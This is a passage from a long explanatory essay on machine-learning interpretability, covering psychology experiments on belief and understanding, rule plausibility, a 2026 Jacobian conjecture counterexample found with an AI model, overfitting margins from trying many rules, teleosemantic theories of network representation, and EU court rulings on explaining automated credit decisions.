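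Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone then tested whether such beliefs affect decisions, in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). Participants read crime reports that included statements marked as false, and some also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. These distracted readers recommended about 11 years in prison when the false statements made the crime look worse, and about six when the statements made it look less serious. Readers without the extra task recommended about seven and six years, respectively.

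The first two experiments were small. Each student in the Hopi experiment answered questions about only two interrupted false sentences, so the 35% figure comes from about 70 answers. Interruption also raised the share of false sentences that students called true, from 21% to 33%, but this increase fell just short of statistical significance.

Hasson and colleagues suspected that the result depended on the sentences used. Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells a student almost nothing about twyrins. She has to remember "a twyrin is a doctor" and also that this is false, and an interruption may make her forget the second part. But learning that a man doesn't own a television suggests something about him, which she can remember directly.

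They showed 20 students a series of faces, each with a statement marked true or false of that person. After some faces, they interrupted the students with a tone to classify as high or low. The interruption again harmed memory for falsehood and not for truth when the statements were uninformative if false, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast". It had no such effect when the statements were informative if false.

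A second experiment tested belief more directly. Sixteen students read statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best", and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a word. On average, they took 626 milliseconds to recognise related words such as "optimist" if they knew the statement was true, 721 if they knew it was false, and 698 if they hadn't yet been told. On Spinoza's view, they should have believed the statements they hadn't been told about, and been as fast as with the true ones.

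The students were not reliably slower to recognise words like "pessimist", as they should have been if waiting to learn whether a statement was true had slowed them down in general. The experiment was even smaller than Gilbert's, but it is good evidence against the claim that people believe everything they understand.

### Later replications

In *Plausibility matters* (2022), Vorms, Harris and colleagues repeated the Hopi experiment with statements that varied in plausibility. The bias towards "true" did not hold for implausible statements, which people seemed to treat as false from the start. This difference conflicts with Spinoza's view that people accept every statement before they assess it.

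Part of the explanation may be guessing, as Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, argue. They had 328 people study statements such as "In France, you can marry a dead person", which is true, and later asked what label each had carried. Nobody interrupted the participants. Let $D$ be the chance that a person recognises a statement and $d$ the chance that she then remembers its label. If she has forgotten only the label, she answers "true" by guessing with chance $a$, and if she doesn't recognise the statement at all, with chance $g$. The chance that she calls a statement "true" when its label said "false" is then

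$$D(1-d)\,a+(1-D)\,g.$$

With Ford and Nadarevic's estimates, this comes to about 10% for plausible statements and 7% for implausible ones. Yet people who recognised a statement remembered the "false" label better if the statement was plausible (76% against 62%). They made fewer mistakes about the implausible statements because they tended to guess that these were false. If they had guessed the same way about both kinds, they would have made more mistakes about the implausible ones. So a wrong answer in such an experiment doesn't show that a person believed the statement when she read it.

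*Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* (Nadarevic and Bell, 2024) also separated memory from guessing, using claims about invented brands. If people make a mental note only of falsehoods, they should confuse claims marked as true with claims that nobody has checked, and remember "true" labels less well than "false" ones. The 208 participants remembered both equally well. This experiment had no interruptions either, but the paper reports that earlier studies that accounted for guessing also supported Descartes's view.

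Not all recent evidence points this way. *Processing of veracity cues* tested memory for descriptions of events and found that people more often mistook information marked as false for true. *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) found that false statements can affect what people believe about other things. Participants read statements such as "No U.S. astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986", and knew some of the statements were false. Later, they were less inclined to believe the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003.

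Familiarity can't easily explain this, because it usually makes statements seem more true. Mikell and Powell found the effect in three preregistered experiments with more than 1,000 people in total. It was small in the last experiment, where they reminded people on every trial that the statements could be false.

Reading a false claim can therefore leave a reader partly believing it, especially if the reader is busy. So a hospital has a practical reason to delete a faulty rule instead of leaving it on the ward with a warning. But even if Spinoza was right that people at first believe whatever they understand, they still understand a claim after they reject it. The doctor who has decided that the asthma rule is dangerous still knows what it says.

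### What makes a rule acceptable

Studies of learned models have also found that people's acceptance of a model depends on more than understanding it. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish three aspects of interpretability:

- *Syntactic* interpretability is the comprehensibility that they measure by counting a user's mistakes.
- *Epistemic* interpretability is how well the model fits what the user already knows. One model is more *justifiable* than another if it violates fewer of the constraints that her prior knowledge imposes.
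- *Pragmatic* interpretability is how well the model serves her purpose. One model is more *plausible* than another if she is more likely to accept it.

Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Pazzani and colleagues in which experts found rules more acceptable if they respected constraints of the kind a doctor might set, such as that more admissions never lower a patient's risk. A model can also be comprehensible and justifiable without being plausible. For example, "tomorrow will be about as warm as today" is clear and agrees with experience, but few people would accept it as the explanation for a weather forecast.

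On this account, users have to comprehend a model before they can compare it with what they know, which agrees with the argument about rejection. But truth is not one of the three aspects. The asthma rule contradicted what doctors knew but matched the records, and the phlogiston theory was justifiable to many 18th-century chemists even though it was false.

Machine learning researchers often assume that people prefer short rules. To test this, Fürnkranz and colleagues generated 158 pairs of rules, usually one short and one long, about traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, films and poisonous mushrooms. They chose these subjects so that ordinary people would understand the rules but couldn't reliably tell whether they were true. They asked participants on a crowdsourcing website to rate which rule in a pair was more plausible, on a five-point scale, and told them not to worry about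 checking the facts.

Across five experiments, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgments. They showed no general preference for shorter rules, and they preferred longer ones in two of the four subject areas.

Fürnkranz and colleagues relate this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Preferring a longer rule isn't always a mistake. If we add a condition $B$ to the rule "if $A$, then $C$", the new rule can't apply to more cases, because

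$$P(A\wedge B)\le P(A),$$

but it may be more accurate on the cases that remain, since $P(C\mid A\wedge B)$ can be higher than $P(C\mid A)$. In this study, though, most pairs were similar in accuracy or in the number of cases they covered, so the extra conditions gave people little real reason to prefer the longer rule.

The raters were paid seven cents a judgment and gave their first impressions, and a doctor rating rules about her own patients might answer differently. The ratings are still a reason not to treat people's approval of a model as a sign that it is true. A company could add conditions to its model to get users to accept it, even if those conditions made no difference to its accuracy.

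### Catching a model's mistakes

If people can understand a model without believing it, showing them how it works should help them notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments that tested this with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model with either two features or eight. Some could see the weight on each feature, while others saw only the apartment's details and the model's prediction. The models were otherwise equivalent, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from what they were shown.

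People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at working out what it would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely than other participants did. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see a model's weights were worse at noticing and correcting it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave these participants too much to take in, which distracted them from the unusual apartment.

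These people understood the model better but were less able to tell when it was wrong. The result is compatible with the pneumonia project, where doctors could check the whole model against their medical knowledge. The participants here judged one apartment at a time, and few were likely to be property experts.

Explanations in words carry a similar risk. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. They relied more on the model's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The contradictions could help only people who understood the explanation well enough to notice them.

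An explanation is most useful for catching mistakes when it makes an answer easier to check. In 2023 Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes to solve with sometimes incorrect advice from a simulated AI system. In hard mazes, people followed less of the wrong advice if they saw an explanation, because checking the explanation took less effort than solving the maze. In easy mazes, where people could check the answer themselves, the explanation made little difference. The readmission rule's odd prediction is also easy to check, but only if the nurse thinks to ask about a 69-year-old with ten admissions.

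## Whether a model's origin bears on its meaning and truth

The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing, when he saw a snake seize its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because it explains how benzene behaves in experiments, regardless of how Kekulé thought of it. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, meaning how somebody arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, meaning the reasons for accepting it, and he left the study of discovery to psychologists.

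People who judge a claim only by its origin commit the genetic fallacy. A nurse would commit it if she rejected the readmission rule just because a computer had found it. Some appeals to origin are reasonable. For example, a train timetable deserves more trust if the railway published it. But its origin is only evidence that it is accurate, and we could get better evidence by watching the trains.

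If Reichenbach's distinction holds for learned models, people can judge whether a model is true without considering how an algorithm found it. A mathematical discovery from 2026 closely fits this view.

### A counterexample found with AI

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map sends nearby points to different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points end up in the same place, however far apart they start.

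In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found using the company's language model Fable 5, as Monash Lens reported in *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. With $u = 1+xy$, the map is

$$F(x,y,z)=\big(u^3z+y^2u(4+3xy),\;\; y+3xu^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\;\; 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\big).$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ to the same point, $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. We can check this by hand. For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is $2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}{2}=0$.

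The mathematician Terence Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification" in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He adds that brute force was unlikely to find the map, because more than a thousand terms in the determinant have to cancel. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked the map with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). None of these checks uses any information about Fable, and the map would refute the conjecture however Alpöge had found it.

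The calculation proves that the map works without explaining why such a map exists. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain that the AI gave no explanation. They found simple properties that explain which combinations of variables appear in the formulas, but not their coefficients.

Tao presents a fuller explanation that other mathematicians worked out after the announcement. It starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of the three can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. This is why three points can end up in the same place. One step still depends on what Tao calls a miracle, for which he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. The explanation comes entirely from the algebra, so mathematicians didn't need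 to know how Fable reached the map.

### The same 60 mistakes with a different history

The evidence for the readmission rule is that it made 60 mistakes on 500 patients, since nobody can verify the rule by algebra. The margin of about 6.1 percentage points assumed that the hospital had fixed the rule before seeing how those patients fared. That assumption would be false if an analyst had tried a million rules on the same 500 patients and kept the best one, even if it was the same rule with the same 60 mistakes.

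When the hospital had 45 candidate rules, we multiplied Hoeffding's limit for a single rule by 45. This relies on the union bound, the fact that the chance of at least one of several things happening is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For $M$ rules, it gives

$$P\big(|\hat L(h)-L(h)|\ge\varepsilon \text{ for at least one } h\big)\ \le\ 2M\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

If we set the right-hand side to $\delta$ and solve for the margin, we get

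$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 500$, the margin is 6.1 points for one rule and 13.2 points for a million. With the larger margin, the true error rate could be as high as 25.2%. Always predicting "no readmission" was wrong for 19.1% of the Australian patients, so the test no longer shows that the rule does better.

The wider margin allows for luck. If a million rules each predicted by tossing a coin, every one would be wrong half the time in the long run, but the luckiest would typically make only about 196 mistakes on the 500 patients instead of 250.

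The rule's true error rate is the same in both stories. Its history affects only how precisely we can estimate that rate from the 60 mistakes, and this effect grows slowly with the number of rules tried. Going from one rule to a million only about doubles the margin. The union bound also makes the margin wider than necessary, because many of the million rules would make nearly identical predictions, giving the analyst fewer chances to get lucky than the bound allows for.

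This problem routinely occurs on a smaller scale. Stein and Raidl describe how researchers test a trained network and, if it does badly, adjust the settings and train again. Suppose they do this up to 20 times with the same 500 patients, learn only whether each network passed, and stop at the first success. The formula with $M=20$ gives a margin of 8.2 points. If they also look at which patients each network got wrong, $M=20$ is too low, because they can adapt the next network to those patients.

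Sometimes no number makes sense in the formula. This can happen with data leakage, when information from the test cases reaches the model during training, for example because the same patient's records are in both sets. In the worst case, the model has stored all 500 answers and makes no mistakes on them, whatever its true error rate. An auditor with only the finished model and the 500 records could not tell whether any margin applied, or which one.

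### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have long debated a similar question about scientific theories. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a science of AI must study training, describes a prediction Charles Darwin made in 1862. He had seen an orchid from Madagascar with nectar at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long, and inferred that some moth must have a tongue long enough to reach it. Naturalists discovered the moth more than four decades later. If Darwin had already known about the moth, his theory would have accommodated it rather than predicted it.

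In the 19th century, William Whewell thought successful predictions gave a theory special support, while John Stuart Mill thought they mainly impressed the uninformed. A good argument for Mill's side is that the logical relation between a theory and a fact is the same whichever came first. The argument clearly holds for the Jacobian counterexample.

In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued that prediction matters because of overfitting. Someone who has already seen the data can choose a theory that fits its chance patterns, which someone predicting the data can't do. But if we know exactly how she chose the theory, we learn nothing more from the order of events. The union bound supports their argument, because it depends on how many candidates there were, not on when they were written. If someone wrote the readmission rule years after the 500 patients went home, without knowing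 anything about what happened to them, the margin would still be 6.1 points.

Reichenbach could accept all of this by treating the analyst's search as part of the justification. That seems the best way to keep his distinction, but it makes the distinction a weaker reason to ignore where a model came from. We still need to know that the analyst tried a million rules, even if it doesn't matter whether the idea of using age came to her in a dream.

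### Two networks with the same weights

The readmission rule would mean the same thing if random typing had produced it, because the hospital's file defines its terms. A network's internal activations have no such definitions, and some philosophers think that what they represent depends on how the network came to have them.

These philosophers start from a problem that Jerry Fodor raised for the idea that a state represents whatever causes it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a brain state that dogs usually cause but a horse sometimes causes in poor light. If causes alone determine what the state represents, it represents "dog, or horse in poor light", so the state is not wrong when a horse causes it.

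Teleological theories solve this by appealing to functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most of them define a thing's function as what selection favoured it for. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because only the pumping helped our ancestors survive. A diseased heart has this function even if it can't pump. Similarly, a state can have the function of detecting dogs even when a horse triggers it.

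Fred Dretske held that a state represents something if selection or learning recruited it to indicate that thing and to produce behaviour as a result. He worried about certain marine bacteria that can't tolerate oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into mud with little oxygen. A person with a bar magnet can draw them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them, but it is unclear whether the magnets then misrepresent where the oxygen is or correctly indicate the local magnetic field. Ruth Millikan looked instead at whatever uses the signal. The parts of a bacterium that act on the magnets' pull need it to lead away from oxygen, so on her view the signal is wrong when the bar magnet draws the bacterium up.

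Neither theory requires millions of years of evolution, since learning can also select states. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) proposes that a set of weights in a language model gets its function from its role in reducing the loss during training.

Donald Davidson's Swampman shows how much these theories depend on history. Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a swamp and, by pure coincidence, the swamp's particles form an exact duplicate of him. We can do the same with two readmission networks. The hospital trained one on patient records, while a random number generator happened to produce exactly the same weights for the other. In both, a certain activation is high for frail patients and raises the predicted risk. Here is what several accounts imply about it, if we count training as a kind of selection:

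| Account | In the trained network | In the chance-made network |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Represents frailty if training recruited it to indicate frailty | Represents nothing |
| Millikan | Represents whatever later layers needed it to match during training | Represents nothing |
| Nicholas Shea | Represents frailty if learning from feedback stabilised it in that role | Represents nothing yet, but could after further learning |
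| Jacqueline Harding | Represents frailty if it carries the information, the network uses it, and it can misrepresent | Same as in the trained network |

Harding's conditions, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi set them out, concern only the finished network, so they can't distinguish the hospital's trained network from the chance-made one. A downloaded copy of the hospital's network differs from the chance-made one because the copy's weights came from the training.

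Dretske's theory has trouble even with the trained network. In his strict sense, a state indicates frailty only if the patient is certain to be frail whenever the state occurs, at least under the background conditions in which the network learned it. A real network's activation would almost certainly be high for some healthy patients in the training data.

The more general objection is that these theories seem wrong about the chance-made network. Davidson's friends could chat with Swampman and never notice a difference, yet according to these theories he has no thoughts about anything. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls this "an arguably bad result". Similarly, the chance-made network would make the same 60 mistakes as its twin, and experiments on it would give the same results.

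Some philosophers have tried to soften the verdict. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, allows that Swampman's states can acquire content if the structures behind them persist for a reason that gives them a function. By that standard, the activation might come to represent frailty if the hospital kept the chance-made network because it worked. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an online essay, goes further and holds that Swampman's thoughts are meaningful from the start, because they are still best understood as optimised to match the world. This view seems more natural, but it gives up the idea that actual history determines content.

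History does help with a question the experiments left open, which is whether a network's departure from an algorithm on a single input is a mistake. If researchers trained the network to give correct answers, we have a reason to call the departure a mistake. For the chance-made network, the only standard comes from the people who use it. The hospital can still call its predictions wrong, because the hospital decided what they stand for, but it hasn't decided what the activations inside the network stand for.

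### What training gives a language model

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply these ideas to language models, which learn mostly by predicting the next word in a text. They ask whether a state inside such a model can be about dogs or uranium, rather than just about words, without a person to interpret it. For this they require that the state carries information about the thing, and that selection favoured the state because it carried that information.

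They think language models easily meet the requirement about information. People who write about uranium have been influenced by uranium, if only through other people's writing, and most people's thoughts about uranium have the same indirect source.

The requirement about selection is harder to meet, because training a model to predict words rewards it for being right about text rather than about the world. But most companies train their chatbots further on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and factual accuracy is one of the usual criteria. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this further training favours internal states that carry information about the world.

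They suggest more tentatively that predicting text is sometimes enough. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Researchers found that it tracked which squares were "mine", "yours" or "empty". Changing a piece from "yours" to "mine" inside the network changed its predictions to fit the altered board.

Jumbly Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), finds it odd that a relatively marginal stage of training should determine whether a language model has meaning, when that stage isn't what makes such models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and meaning are separate matters, since some simple animals have states with meaning. The reply is fair, but the stage has a more serious problem. In this stage, raters can reward only what they believe to be accurate.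 If most of them share a false belief, training favours the states that help the model repeat it. It is then unclear whether the function of those states is to track the truth or what raters accept, much as it was unclear what the bacteria's magnets indicated.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider a model that has only learned to predict text but, by luck, ends up with the same weights as a fully trained chatbot. They conclude that any states that owe their meaning to the chatbot's later training mean nothing in the lucky model. No experiment on the two models could detect this difference, whatever alignment maps it used. In a later post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the best theory of content for networks may differ substantially from the theories philosophers developed for animals.

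Rüping's kind of understanding depends little on this dispute. A researcher who knows what an activation responds to and how the network uses it can work out what the network will predict, equally well for the trained network and for an identical one produced by chance. She needs to know the network's history only to say that the activation is wrong about a patient by the network's own standard as well as by hers.

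### Explaining a mechanism by its history

The computer scientist Naomi Saphra has a different reason for caring about a network's origin. She argues that without knowing a network's history, researchers may mistake a pleasing story for an explanation. Her 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, compares researchers who study only finished networks to pre-Darwinian Europeans, who saw a bird feeding a cuckoo chick as a generous host. People who know how cuckoos evolved can see that the cuckoo is exploiting the bird.

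Her best example concerns image classifiers in which some neurons respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Saphra explains in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that networks perform better if researchers prevent these neurons from developing during training, even though the neurons seem necessary for recognising cats. Biderman and colleagues, who include Saphra, cite later work that found the neurons to be leftovers from early training, like the human tailbone.

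Researchers can also disable a neuron in the finished network. Saphra accepts that causal claims require interventions, but she worries that such experiments are easy to misread. If disabling a neuron ruins a model's French, the neuron may handle French, or it may just interact strongly with many other parts. The timing of changes during training can help distinguish such explanations. In one type of language model, an internal structure that reflected grammar appeared suddenly, and the model got better at difficult grammar soon afterwards. Researchers then changed when the structure appeared and confirmed that it had helped cause the improvement.

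This is good evidence about what the structure does, and a researcher with only the finished model would not have it. But evidence for an explanation need not be part of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes studying training to explain how mechanisms form from studying it to answer questions about the model itself. Saphra describes her aim as finding out why a model works the way it does, whereas most researchers ask how it works. Biologists similarly distinguish how an eye focuses light from why animals have eyes.

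Suppose a random number generator happened to produce an exact copy of an image classifier that has unneeded cat neurons. The neurons are just as unneeded in the copy, and any correct account of how the classifier recognises cats also applies to the copy. Only the claim that the neurons are left over from early training is false of the copy, which was never trained. So a mechanism can be explained completely without mentioning its history, even if researchers need the history to find the explanation. They don't always need it. In 2018, for example, Morcos and colleagues deleted neurons from trained networks and found that a neuron's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance.

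Saphra grants that people can make simple claims about a finished model without watching it learn. She gives eyes, hearts and brains as examples of organs whose purpose seemed obvious to ancient people, who thought the brain was for cooling.

Her case is strongest when researchers want to know about more than one network. Biderman and colleagues cite a study that followed language models of different sizes through training and found that the general mechanisms were consistent, but the neurons involved changed considerably. Other studies have found that even the general mechanism can vary between training runs. If the hospital retrains its network every year on new records, a perfect explanation of this year's network may not apply to next year's. To find out what the two will share, researchers have to study how training produces them.

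## What the word interpretability should cover

Researchers who follow a network through training and researchers who experiment on the finished network both call their work interpretability. Suppose a company offers a hospital an "interpretable" readmission model. The company might mean that a nurse can tell what the model predicts, that an engineer can prove which solution its training reaches, that a doctor can learn something about patients from it, or that its code is published. The hospital should ask which of these the company means, because a model can have some of these properties and lack the others.

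### Keeping the word for content

Rüping's definition, and mostly Bibal and Frénay's survey, use "interpretability" only for people's understanding of a model's content. Lipton's KDnuggets article gives a reason to exclude accuracy. We can measure the accuracy of any model, however opaque, yet people call only some accurate models interpretable.

Rüping adds a practical reason to separate belief from understanding. He thought surveying experts was the most promising way to measure interpretability, but he noticed that a model may seem clearer to people when it agrees with what they already know. Two doctors from rival schools of medicine could therefore give the same rule different marks for clarity. A researcher who makes the distinction will know to correct for this, for instance by testing what the doctors can do with the rule. Rüping also wanted a test because some people claim to understand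 a model when they don't.

Bibal and Frénay keep acceptability and justifiability out of the concept too, since experts can judge neither without an interpretable model.

### Rüping's three goals

Rüping nevertheless sets accuracy and efficiency beside understandability as goals of his thesis. He includes accuracy because we can always produce a trivial hypothesis that is easy to understand but unconnected to the data, such as "every patient will return within 30 days". He therefore calls interpretability meaningful only in relation to validity. In his conclusions he goes further and writes that an interpretable model must be both easy to understand and accurate enough to reflect the true structures behind the data.

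That conflicts with his first chapter only in how he uses the word "interpretable". In that chapter, "rhinoceroses can fly" was very easy to understand, and he never suggests that a false model is harder to understand. He ends by warning that "nothing is more misleading than correctly understanding a false model", which would make no sense if nobody could correctly understand one.

His mathematics supports this reading. He proposes giving the user a simple global model to read, and adding more complicated local models that correct its mistakes in a few small regions. The user needs to understand the global model and the descriptions of the regions, but not the local models. Let $f_G$ be the global model, $C_1,\dots,C_k$ the regions, and $\text{comp}$ a measure of complexity, such as the number of features. One of his learning tasks is then

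$$\min\ \text{comp}(f_G)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{combined model is wrong})<\epsilon,\qquad P\Big(\bigcup_{i=1}^{k} C_i\Big)<\tau.$$

Rüping calls a solution "interpretability-optimal". The algorithm minimises complexity and considers accuracy only by limiting the errors of the combined model. This suggests that he did not count accuracy as part of interpretability, since otherwise he would hardly have needed a separate limit.

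The limit $\tau$ is meant to make the global model a good guide to the combined one, but it didn't always work. In an experiment on songs from the website Garageband.com, Rüping set $\tau$ to 5%, but the two models disagreed about 14.7% of the songs. A user who understood the global model perfectly could still have been misled about the combined one.

Accuracy is therefore best seen as a condition on when a model is worth understanding. But a bad model is well worth understanding if somebody is about to use it, as the doctors in the pneumonia project found with the asthma rule.

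Rüping used "efficiency" mainly to mean that methods for making models understandable should run fast enough for people to inspect and adjust a model freely. Bibal and Frénay took it to mean the time a user has to grasp the model, since any model could be called understandable given infinite time. The speed of the software is a separate matter, but the user's time belongs in a definition of understanding, because people can't understand a model that would take a lifetime to work through.

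### Wider definitions

Lipton's algorithmic transparency extends "interpretability" to the learning algorithm. This is appealing because someone who understands the algorithm may be able to tell whether it found the best model of its kind and how well the model will do on new cases. But a nurse could know both and still have no idea what the model predicts.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, define the field as the use of models to extract "relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data". Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a problem they have chosen. This definition suits scientists, who usually care more about their subject than about the model, as when a biologist trains a network on genetic data to learn about genes.

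This definition has a problem because knowledge has to be true. Suppose a nurse works out what a badly overfitted rule predicts. She has learned something about the rule but nothing about patients, so by this definition she hasn't interpreted anything, even though this may be how she discovers that the rule is bad. Beisbart and Räz quote a later version of the definition, which covers relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model". That version includes what the nurse did, but it also uses one word for both learning about patients and learning about a model.

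Murdoch and colleagues do separate the two when they discuss errors. They distinguish a model's predictive accuracy from an interpretation's descriptive accuracy, or faithfulness to what the model learned. Suppose a network is wrong about 12% of patients, and a simple rule meant to describe it disagrees with it about 10%. If the predictions are all yes or no, the rule is right whenever it disagrees with the network about a patient the network got wrong. Let $q$ be the share of such patients. The rule's own error rate is then

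$$12\% + 10\% - 2q,$$

which can be anything from 2% to 22%, because $q$ lies between 0 and 10%. An imperfect description of the network could therefore be a much better guide to patients than the network itself, or a much worse one.

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) uses an even wider definition, which includes any use of machine learning that gives people understandable insights into data, a model or its output. A program that sorted patients into three useful groups would qualify even if nobody understood how it sorted them. Murdoch and colleagues had already warned that interpretability in its most general form hardly differs from data science and applied statistics.

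Physicists have extended the term differently. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure, including its training procedure. They add that a full understanding depends on whether people can query the model, whether its developers have released the code and parameters, how well they have documented the training, and whether others could retrain it. They reason that nobody can interpret a model without access to it, however simple it is.

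Access matters in practice, but it isn't a property of the model. If a company keeps the readmission rule secret and later emails it to the hospital, the nurse can then understand it, although the rule hasn't changed. The ability to retrain a model has even less to do with understanding it. If the hospital lost its old records, nobody could repeat the search that produced the rule, but the nurse would understand it as well as before.

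Gambhir and colleagues use a separate term, "explainability", for connecting a model to what scientists already know about the subject. This roughly splits Rüping's definition, with reasoning about what follows from a model under interpretability and relating the model to real things mostly under explainability. They hold that people must interpret at least part of a model before they can explain it.

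### Interpreting an explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, put explanation and interpretation in the opposite order. In their view, we start with an explanation and interpret it to produce another explanation that is easier to understand.

Erasmus and colleagues argue that neural networks are already explainable. On one traditional account, we explain a fact by deducing it from a general law and the particular circumstances. For example, we can deduce a single neuron's activation from its weights, its bias and its inputs, such as a patient's details. A network with a billion weights needs a far longer deduction, but they point out that length doesn't make a deduction invalid. As networks grow, people lose the ability to understand the explanation.

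One of their examples comes close to the logician's idea of interpretation. Suppose a reader doesn't know what the variable $v$ stands for in an explanation of how a network classifies breast tissue. She investigates how the developers set up the system, finds that $v$ stands for tissue that looks white on an X-ray, and replaces $v$ with those words throughout. The new explanation has the same form as the old one, but she can now relate it to patients.

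Beisbart and Räz find the distinction between explaining and interpreting rather stipulative. They argue that explainability can't be trivial, because computer scientists work hard to make networks explainable. Erasmus and colleagues have a fair answer to this. They think people who ask for explainability often really want explanations they can understand.

The other objection is harder to answer. Beisbart and Räz say that computer scientists who want interpretability usually want to understand a model and its behaviour, not to improve an explanation they already have. The same is true of the nurse, who wants to know what the readmission rule predicts and may never have asked anyone to explain a prediction. Beisbart and Räz would treat interpretability and explainability as the same thing and define both in terms of understanding.

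### Doing without the word

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan prefers to discuss the ends that interpretability serves rather than interpretability itself. Krishnan argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a proposed technical definition captures it. The paper also argues that people who speak of a "black box problem" mistake one possible solution for the problem, as when a bank that wants to avoid discrimination assumes it needs a readable model.

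Beisbart and Räz's earlier objection was that interpretability may be valuable in itself or useful for many ends. They also cite a 2021 study by Langer and colleagues, which treats understanding as central to meeting the various demands people make of AI systems. Erasmus and colleagues accept that other solutions exist, but don't think this is a reason to stop defining the word.

Krishnan's advice works well for a hospital writing a contract. The hospital can ask for a model whose predictions a nurse can work out, a held-out test on its own patients, and a record of the training data, instead of asking for an "interpretable" model. But the first of these is still a request for understanding, and people need a name for that. They can use "interpretability" in its narrow sense, while accuracy, training and access already have names.

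### What European law requires

European lawmakers have mostly stated their goals, as Krishnan recommends. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them.

In 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can itself be such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the ruling left open how much people are entitled to know about the logic behind these decisions. The court addressed that question in case C-203/22 (*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)*, 2025), in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit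 assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

The EU Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. The firm must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied so that the customer can understand which of their data it used. Sending a complicated formula is not enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may be.

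This requirement concerns the model's content. It also fits the definition by Erasmus and colleagues surprisingly well, since a credit agency with a formula already has an explanation of the score and must turn it into one the customer can understand. Murdoch and colleagues' original definition fits less well, because the customer is entitled to know how the firm used her data even if the score reflects no real relationship between such data and unpaid bills.

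The judgment also deals with how to verify that the firm's information is accurate. That is a question of descriptive accuracy, since a firm could describe a bad model truthfully. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a firm worried about revealing a trade secret has to take the matter to an authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. A customer might therefore understand how a model treated her without ever having access to it, which is a good reason not to make access part of interpretability.

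Beisbart and Räz think that people who invoke a right to explanation want the reasons that justify a decision. Those reasons could be the facts the decision relied on, or the evidence that those facts predict the outcome. If a firm tells a customer that two recent changes of address lowered her score, she knows which facts it relied on. She still doesn't know whether people who move often are less likely to pay their bills, and she would need evidence about the model's validity to find out.

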